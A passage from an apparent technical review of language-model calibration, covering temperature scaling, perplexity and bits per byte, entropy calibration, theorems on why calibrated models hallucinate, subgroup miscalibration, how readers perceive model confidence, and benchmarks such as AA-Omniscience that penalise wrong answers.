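A temperature fitted on matching questions helped every model, but the one fitted on Alpaca made two of the four worse. Alpaca's answers are free text, so its temperature suits predicting the next word of a paragraph rather than choosing between A, B, C and D. Anthropic's three tests probably had more in common. If so, a temperature may transfer only between question sets that share a format, but neither study tested this directly.

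CALM, Jin and colleagues' method, fine-tunes the model with a training loss that makes predictions less concentrated while requiring the model to keep fitting the training answers. It lowered ECE for all four models without any multiple-choice training data. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and results for Mistral and Llama varied noticeably between repeated runs. When matching questions were available, plain temperature scaling calibrated every model better than CALM did, without changing the models' answers.

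They also trained the models on one set of open questions and tested them on TriviaQA. Confidence was the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. Average ECE was 8.5 points without correction and 6.7 with CALM. The uncorrected error was much smaller than for the multiple-choice letters, so any method had less to correct.

### Worked examples and missing scores

Several of the best-known results come from few-shot tests, although papers often cite them as evidence about language models in general.

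| Study | Worked examples in the prompt | Measures besides ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | None and five; up to 20 for self-evaluation | Brier score for self-evaluation |
| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Five | None (SmoothECE in place of binned ECE) |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | None | Brier score |
| Michael and colleagues | None, only a template for the reply | Overconfidence |
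| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | None, only a sample reply | Brier score |
| Zhou and colleagues | Eight | Brier score, ranking of right and wrong answers |
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | None in the main prompt | Largest gap, overconfidence |

The best evidence that base models are calibrated when they answer in their own words comes from prompts with five examples. Examples show a model what form of answer to give, so without them it may put more probability on replies that aren't answers. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with examples than without, and Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found the same with GPT-3. The base models in the June 2026 comparison had low ECEs on multiple-choice questions without examples, but none of these studies includes a comparable zero-shot test of open-ended answers.

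None of the studies in the table reports NLL over the answers as a measure of reliability. Including it would have changed the assessment of some models. Gemma 3 4B with its chat template was right on 58% of the MMLU questions, and its ECE of 0.42 is about equal to its error rate, so it must have assigned nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. If its wrong answers had a confidence of 99%, the correct option got at most 1%, for a loss of at least 4.6 on each of those questions. Those losses alone would bring its average NLL to at least 1.9, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess among four options.

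## The log-likelihood of held-out text

Developers also use NLL to measure how well a language model predicts running text, such as articles, stories or code, that they kept out of its training data. This requires no labels, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Someone who wants to use a model zero-shot on court rulings could therefore compute NLL on any collection of rulings, even without the labelled examples that ECE requires.

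### Perplexity and bits per byte

In a text of $T$ tokens, the model gives each token $x_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it. Token-level NLL is the average loss, perplexity is its exponential, and bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, $B$:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \mathrm{perplexity} = e^{\mathrm{NLL}}, \qquad \mathrm{bits\ per\ byte} = \frac{T \cdot \mathrm{NLL}}{B \ln 2}$$

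If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 to three held-out tokens, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 nats. The mean NLL is 1.07 nats and the perplexity is 2.9, about the same as for a uniform choice among three tokens. If the tokens span 12 bytes, the total loss of 3.22 nats, or 4.64 bits, comes to 0.39 bits per byte.

A second model might split the same 12 bytes into six shorter tokens and give the whole string the same probability, 0.04.

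| | Tokens | Mean NLL | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 1.07 | 2.92 | 0.39 |
| Second model | 6 | 0.54 | 1.71 | 0.39 |

The models predict the text equally well. The second has a lower perplexity only because it divides the same loss among more tokens. The number of bytes depends only on the text, so bits per byte is the only one of these three figures that is comparable between models with different tokenizers. It still isn't comparable between different texts. In UTF-8, a Russian letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one, so the same uncertainty per letter gives Russian half the bits per byte.

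Perplexity is much older than large language models, but its zero-shot use goes back to GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight language-modelling benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it beat the best earlier results on seven.

### What a low loss rewards

The average negative log-likelihood gives every token the same weight, so a rare but serious error hardly changes it. Suppose a 1,000-token medical leaflet states one dose, and a model gives the correct figure a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The loss on that token rises by 4.5 nats, but the mean rises by only 0.0045, which would raise perplexity from 7.39 to 7.42.

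A model can have accurate probabilities for the next token and still write nonsense. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly generate gibberish.

NLL also rewards a model for imitating false statements. Suppose 70% of the pages that complete a sentence give the truth and 30% repeat a myth. The lowest possible loss is 0.61 nats, which a model reaches by giving the myth a probability of 30%. A model that gave the truth 99% and the myth 1% would have a loss of 1.39 nats.

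Text without errors can have a similar effect. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named person had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but nearly all sentences of this kind that a model makes up will be false.

The score means little if the test text was in the training data, which is hard to rule out for models trained on much of the web. Suppose a model with a mean NLL of 2.0 has memorised 5% of the test text, and its loss there is near zero. Its NLL then drops to 1.9 and its perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7, which could be mistaken for a real improvement. Using text published after the developers collected their training data avoids most of this problem, though new pages often quote old ones.

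### Predicting accuracy on tasks

Held-out loss is a fairly good guide to average ability, as Tran and colleagues' results for Plex suggested. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and three co-authors compared about 30 public language models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as loss per character fell.

Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of base models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed the compute used to pretrain it. They did this first for the log-likelihood of the correct answer, then at each step of the calculation that turns it into accuracy.

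On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the probabilities to right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

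The log-likelihood of the correct answer doesn't determine whether a model answers correctly, because that also depends on how probability is distributed among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40% on a four-option question. If the other three options have 20% each, the model is right. If one of them has 60%, the model is wrong, although the log-likelihood of the correct answer is the same. More training tends to raise the probability of both the right and wrong options. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel over many questions, because whether an answer is right depends on which option has the highest probability.

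This finding concerns the likelihood of the answers themselves. The likelihood of unrelated text is less directly connected to accuracy on one task, so it is unlikely to be a better guide. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention two more hopeful results from 2024. Du and others reported that task performance becomes predictable once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and Gadre and others found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. Such an average is of limited help to a zero-shot user with one particular task.

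Contamination may have affected this evidence too. INCITE, one of the five model families, behaved slightly differently from the rest, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that its training data contained benchmark questions.

### Entropy calibration

Held-out loss measures how well a model continues text that people wrote. In use, a model continues its own text, so one odd token can throw off everything after it. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested how much this matters by comparing two averages:

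$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{Y}\sim \text{model}}\big[-\ln P(\hat{Y})\big], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim \text{people}}\big[-\ln P(Y)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's own text, and $L$ is the model's log loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Its text tends to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when entropy is too low. As with ECE, a useless model can get a perfect result. For example, a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has equal entropy and log loss.

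The study covered base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising.

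Cao and colleagues then fitted a power law relating this gap to model size. An exponent of zero means the gap does not depend on size, and a negative exponent means larger models have a smaller gap.

| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |
| Predicted by a simple theory | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

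A model 100 times larger has a gap 45% smaller if the exponent is −0.13, and 80% smaller if it is −0.35. Log loss improves with size on all three kinds of text, so a larger model can score better on human text and still have almost the same tendency to drift in long outputs.

The theory in the last row assumes that a model goes off course when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a token after $m$ training examples is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls with more data, because new rare tokens keep appearing. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the chance falls faster. The predictions roughly match the measurements, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

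Instruction tuning and lowering the sampling temperature both reduced entropy and raised log loss on human text. In the largest models, instruction tuning made entropy too low. These results help explain how post-trained models can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Held-out loss is therefore a poor way to compare a base model with its post-trained version, because the post-trained model may answer questions better and still have a higher loss.

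The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can calibrate entropy without raising log loss if another model can accurately predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. The procedure requires too much computation to use in practice.

### Why a good fit can produce falsehoods

Items that occur once in the training data also matter for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Suppose a text is about to give a person's birthday, which the model has never seen. The model does best by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of 5.90 nats. A model that puts 99% on "unknown" and divides the remaining 1% equally among the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats when the text gives a date. Training on NLL therefore favours the model that spreads all its probability over the dates, and if that model writes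 a biography, its date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and Vempala turned this idea into a theorem. They consider a model that generates text without a prompt, after training on $n$ documents drawn independently from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. False statements far outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement likelier than another. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

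$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \mathrm{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $\mathrm{MF}$, the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. It estimates the chance that the next document from the source would contain a new fact, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.
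- $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration. Group together all the statements that the model generates with about the same probability. The model is calibrated if that probability equals the statements' average probability in the source.
- $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones.
- The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as the training data grow.

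If a fifth of the source's probability is on facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model must put about a fifth of its own probability on statements absent from that data. Most of those statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

For example, if there are a million documents, a monofact rate of 20%, miscalibration of 0.03 and a million false statements for every true one, then with 99% probability the hallucination rate is at least 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.006, or about 16%. The bound is much weaker when there are fewer false statements for each true one. Each person's birthday has only 364 false dates, which raises the third term from 0.0003 to 0.82 at the same level of certainty and makes the bound negative.

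The theorem doesn't apply to every kind of fact. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models still invent titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### The 2025 version

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by turning the model into a classifier. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid texts from the source, and half are errors chosen at random. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts, then

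$$\text{error rate of the model} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate of the classifier} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is another measure of miscalibration. If $S$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, $\gamma$ is the difference between the probability of $S$ under the model, $\hat{p}(S)$, and under the source, $p(S)$.

The proof splits twice the classifier's error rate into the probability of the valid texts it rejects, $1 - p(S)$, and the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so that share is at most the model's total probability of producing an accepted error. The probability $1 - p(S)$ is at most $1 - \hat{p}(S) + \gamma$, where $1 - \hat{p}(S)$ is the model's probability of producing a text outside $S$, either a valid text or an error. The valid texts account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$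 of this probability, because each has a model probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

Pretraining should make $\gamma$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the model's NLL. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same argument for calibration over meanings. However, a low $\gamma$ doesn't imply a low ECE, because $\gamma$ covers only one threshold.

The 2025 version also allows for prompts, and for training text that includes "I don't know". For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its lower bound on the error rate is close to the share of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with an actual answer. If that share is 20%, a well-fitted base model should be wrong on about 20% or more of such questions. The correction for sample size weakens this guarantee when the training set is smaller. Before subtracting $\gamma$, the guaranteed rate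 is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the bound, so the bound can't be raised by much.

### Tests of the theorem

Nobody can list all the facts in a web-sized training set, so the direct tests use artificial data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay well below the monofact rate without breaking the bound.

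They also fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% and barely changed accuracy on prompted questions. For two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while repetition early in training lowered them by 8% to 10%. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee that it will.

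Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, hallucination depends on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data. If many facts are missing from that data, a calibrated model has to give such statements some probability. A miscalibrated model that does the same will very probably hallucinate as well, so miscalibration helps only when it restricts the model to statements it has seen. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem if the model still produces unseen statements.

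### Objections and replies

The most common objection is to the conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. Vempala calls them "inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset" in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, but the 2025 paper he co-wrote limits the claim to base models. The paper gives the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. OpenAI also notes in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible if "inevitable" applies only to models that stay calibrated to their training text.

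Another objection is that the assumptions are unrealistic, since real training data contain errors and real users write prompts. Kalai and colleagues answer that dropping the ideal conditions should raise the error rate, so the lower bound would still hold. This is convincing for errors in the data, but less so for the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, because real facts often follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala accept, for example, that a model may hallucinate less about someone who eats the same lunch every day.

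Das and Srivastava also point out that the original framework has no notion of truth independent of the source. A statement counts as a fact if the source could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence missing from Wikipedia.

The most important objection for ECE is that the theorem uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense. It compares how often a model generates a statement with how often the source does, whereas ECE compares confidence in an answer with the chance that the answer is right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". This is true in the theorem's sense. A model that answers "I don't know" where its training text would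 give a date doesn't match the text, but it can still have an ECE of zero on the questions it does answer. GPT-4's higher ECE after post-training is therefore weak support for the theorem, and Kalai and Vempala note that the GPT-4 figures come from a multiple-choice test and measure a different kind of calibration.

The base model that guesses birthdays is well calibrated in both senses. Its confidence in any date is 0.27%, and it is right 0.27% of the time. A reader who sees a single fluent answer can't tell that the model's confidence is so low, but someone who sampled 50 answers would get about 47 different dates.

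## From good scores to a claim of reliability

To get from a good score to the claim that a model is reliable in some use, one needs four premises:

1. The test cases resemble the cases that the model meets in use.
2. Calibration that holds on average also holds for the cases that matter.
3. The confidence that researchers measured is the one that users or software act on.
4. Acting on that confidence leads to better decisions.

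Neither score tests the first three. NLL has some bearing on the fourth, because it averages the losses from many kinds of decision.

### Test cases and the cases met in use

A model's calibration can get much worse when its inputs change, even if the right answers stay the same. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three post-trained language models, zero-shot, whether news articles were real or fake. On one set of 1,500 articles, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 86.9% and an ECE of 0.016, about what sampling noise alone would produce. They then used versions of the same articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, with the fake news in the style of CNN or the New York Times and the real news in the style of a tabloid. Averaged over four sets of rewrites, Llama's accuracy fell to 49% and its ECE rose to 0.335. If the model was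 overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on the rewrites was still about 82%.

ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In a separate comparison, rewriting articles in a neutral or objective tone raised ECE by at most 0.10, while a sensational or emotional tone raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. A single program wrote all the rewrites, and Singh and colleagues can't rule out that its sensational prose would have hurt the models on any task. Such rewriting is also a deliberate attack that most users will never face, but a fake-news detector will, and the rewrites cost only cents per article.

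The evidence from images is more encouraging. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the calibration of the best model families declined slowly as photographs became more corrupted, so the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice. Calibration also declined less in larger models than in smaller ones. However, this evidence is mostly about models trained on ImageNet's labels, and it is a stronger basis for predicting which models will be better calibrated on new data than for predicting how large their calibration errors will be.

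Calibration carries over unchanged if the shift changes only how often each level of confidence occurs. For example, a harder set of questions doesn't hurt calibration if the model gives more of its answers 60% confidence and those answers are still right 60% of the time. NLL still rises, because the questions are harder. Calibration gets worse when answers at a given confidence are right less often than before, as with the rewritten articles.

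A user can check for large shifts with few labels. If a model has 82% confidence and is right 49% of the time, accuracy on 30 checked articles has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 33-point gap would almost certainly show. Detecting a 5-point gap would take several hundred labels.

Inputs outside the label list break the first premise completely, because standard benchmarks contain none. Suppose a user accepts a classifier's answers when its confidence is above 90%, and 95% of those answers are right on the benchmark. If one in ten accepted answers in use is about an object that isn't on the list, and accuracy on the rest stays at 95%, only 85.5% of accepted answers will be right. The best response is to test rejection separately, as Plex did with open set recognition. A user who sets a threshold on a sample of real inputs can also keep unlisted objects in it and count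 them as errors.

### Subgroups whose errors cancel

Suppose a model answers whether road photographs show a pothole. It gives every answer 80% confidence, but it is much more accurate on daytime photographs than on nighttime ones.

| Photographs | Answers | Right | Confidence minus accuracy | NLL | NLL if confidence matched the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,000 | 950 | −0.15 | 0.292 | 0.199 |
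| Night | 1,000 | 650 | +0.15 | 0.708 | 0.647 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.423 |

The model has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is wrong by 15 points on every photograph. Its NLL of 0.500 is exactly that of a model that really is right 80% of the time by day and by night, so NLL doesn't reveal the problem either. On the night photographs alone, its NLL is worse than the 0.693 of a coin toss. (The difference between 0.500 and 0.423 is part of the grouping loss.)

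If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and sending someone to look as a loss of 0.3, a user who trusts the 80% will accept every answer, expecting an average loss of 0.2. At night the average loss from accepting is actually 0.35, so sending someone would be better. The second premise also affects the first. If 90% of the photographs in use are from the night, accuracy drops to 68% and ECE rises to 0.12, even though the model performs the same on each kind of photograph as it did in the test.

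Calibration also varies between real groups, such as languages and types of question. Michael and colleagues found GPT-4o overconfident by 50 points on logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on reading questions, an average error of 32 points. If a test had equal numbers of each and all the answers fell in one bin, ECE would be 18 points, because the two errors would partly cancel.

Some cases that matter may be too rare to affect an average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models running automated systems can take actions to which they assign very low probabilities, and that these actions won't show up in standard calibration measures.

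**Multicalibration** is the main theoretical reply. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018. One chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as night photographs, wet roads and each city. With $C$ for the model's confidence and $A$ equal to 1 for a right answer, the predictions must then satisfy, up to a tolerance $\alpha$,

$$\big\lvert P(A = 1 \mid C = c,\ X \in g) - c \,\big\rvert \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and every } c$$

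The method looks for a group and a level of confidence where the gap exceeds $\alpha$, shifts the confidence of those cases by the gap, and repeats. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. The process still has to end, because removing a gap of $\delta$ from a share $s$ of the cases lowers the mean squared error by $s\,\delta^2$, and that error can't go below zero. In the pothole example, two corrections change the confidences to 95% by day and 65% by night, and the squared error falls from 0.160 to 0.1375.

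The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, so someone has to anticipate "night" as a group or choose a family of groups broad enough to include it. With ten groups, 15 levels of confidence and 50 labelled cases for each combination, a user would also need up to 7,500 labels, which few zero-shot users have. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that average confidence be close to accuracy in each group. With 50 labels per group, a user would be fairly likely to detect a 15-point gap like the one at night, but couldn't tell whether the confidence is right at each level within the group.

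### What a reader sees

For a contrastive model such as CLIP, the third premise is usually easy to satisfy. Software can read the same softmax probabilities that researchers used to compute ECE, provided it uses the same captions. But people who read a language model's answers generally see only text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, but without its probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 (an older Google model) answered MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The table gives the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

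| Model | Model's own probabilities | People reading its default explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The model's probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach the readers. The readers' confidence also had a much higher ECE than the model's, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mainly overconfident. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

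A developer can narrow the gap by putting the model's confidence into words. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's probability, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This selection only simulated a better system, and the models are now old, but the result suggests that calibrated probabilities can help readers if the text conveys them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that hedges on every answer gives readers no information about its confidence.

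They recommend that evaluators assess the confidence expressed in the text separately. ECE for stated confidence is closer to what a user sees than ECE for option letters, but only if the product prompts the model for that number and shows it to the user.

### Whether acting on confidence helps

In selective prediction, software accepts answers above a confidence threshold $t$ and hands over the rest. Two quantities describe the result:

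$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(C \ge t), \qquad \text{risk}(t) = P(A = 0 \mid C \ge t)$$

Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Here is one for 1,000 answers, with the penalty at each threshold if an accepted error counts as 4 and an answer handed over counts as 1.

| Threshold | Answers at this confidence | Right | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
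|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 384 | 40% | 4% | 664 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 168 | 60% | 8% | 592 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 136 | 80% | 14% | 648 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 112 | 100% | 20% | 800 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is the same quantity as in the table of readers and models above. For these answers, AUROC is 0.77. If every answer had the same confidence, it would be 0.5, and the risk would be about 20% at any coverage.

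The model is well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.012, so its user can find the best threshold without any labels. Accepting an answer with confidence $C$ has an expected cost of $4(1 - C)$, which is below 1 when $C$ is above 0.75. Using 0.75 as the threshold accepts the top two groups and gives the lowest cost in the table.

Suppose the same model instead reports 0.99, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.80 for the four groups. The order hasn't changed, so the risk–coverage curve and AUROC stay the same, but the rule now accepts everything and the cost rises from 592 to 800. AUROC measures how good selective prediction could be, but whether a user without labels achieves this depends on calibration. Someone with enough labelled cases can choose the threshold by trial and hardly needs calibration. Calibration is therefore more useful to most zero-shot users than to people who train a model on their own data.

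This helps to interpret the cost analysis in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where the more accurate of two BiT models had a lower cost than the better-calibrated one at abstention rates up to 70%. Minderer and colleagues compared eight pairs of models this way, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-R, and the more accurate model had the lower cost in most scenarios. For users with similar costs, they advise choosing the most accurate model in a family regardless of calibration.

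The comparison gave both models the same abstention rate and therefore the same total penalty for abstaining, so the model with fewer errors among the answers it kept came out ahead. Making one model more overconfident without changing the order of its answers by confidence wouldn't have changed the result. The analysis fits a clinic whose doctors have time to review 30% of the scans, whatever the model's confidence in them. It is less informative about a program that accepts any answer above 75% confidence. The two BiT models had also trained on ImageNet's labels and differed by less than a point in ECE, whereas zero-shot CLIP-type models can differ by 10 points or more.

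Better confidence estimates are also useful only if there is a better alternative to a doubtful answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people read the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and then answered the questions themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them recognise doubtful answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. They mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. The costs in the table above assume that whoever receives a doubtful answer will get it right. If that person is right less than 56% of the time, handing over even the least certain group of answers adds errors.

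### What developers report

Few developers publish the figures users need to examine any of this. In a position paper from September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. The documents for all nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report had included calibration results, but later releases didn't follow its example. The researchers describe their review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases, and it doesn't cover the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

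Reporting calibration would take little extra work for most of these benchmarks, because the developers already know whether each answer was right and need only add a confidence for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to include a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method. The column would help readers compare models, but it can't establish the first two premises, which depend on each user's own cases.

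### Tests that penalise wrong guesses

Some benchmarks now do part of this work without using any probabilities. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, launched AA-Omniscience with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The October 2026 version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology page. A model can answer or decline. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate":

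$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Shortly before that release, the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

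From these figures one can work out roughly how two of the leaders got their scores, leaving partly right answers aside.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 76% |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check every answer, though someone who can might prefer Fable.

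The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and in an earlier set of results the lowest rate, 1%, was that of a small model, MiniCPM5-1B. When a model replaces some of its refusals with right answers, its rate goes up, because the same wrong answers become a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the launch in 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right with a rate of 81%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right with a rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was right on about 44% of the questions it answered and Haiku on about 42%, so Haiku's low rate came mostly from answering far fewer questions.

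These scores depend on what the model did, which is what a reader sees, so they come closer than ECE to meeting the third premise. But each answer yields only one of a few outcomes, and a wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount whether the model was 55% or 99% sure. The net score rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is far too low a threshold for a drug dose. ECE covers the whole range of confidence but does not reward greater knowledge. A model with no knowledge can get a good ECE, but it can't get a good net score.

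The combined ranking still gives more weight to knowledge. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate.

### Scoring abstention above a wrong answer

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.01, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale might still rank an abstention below an answer with errors. They argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason hallucinations survive post-training, since developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

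They propose putting a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper's text gives 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of zero there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

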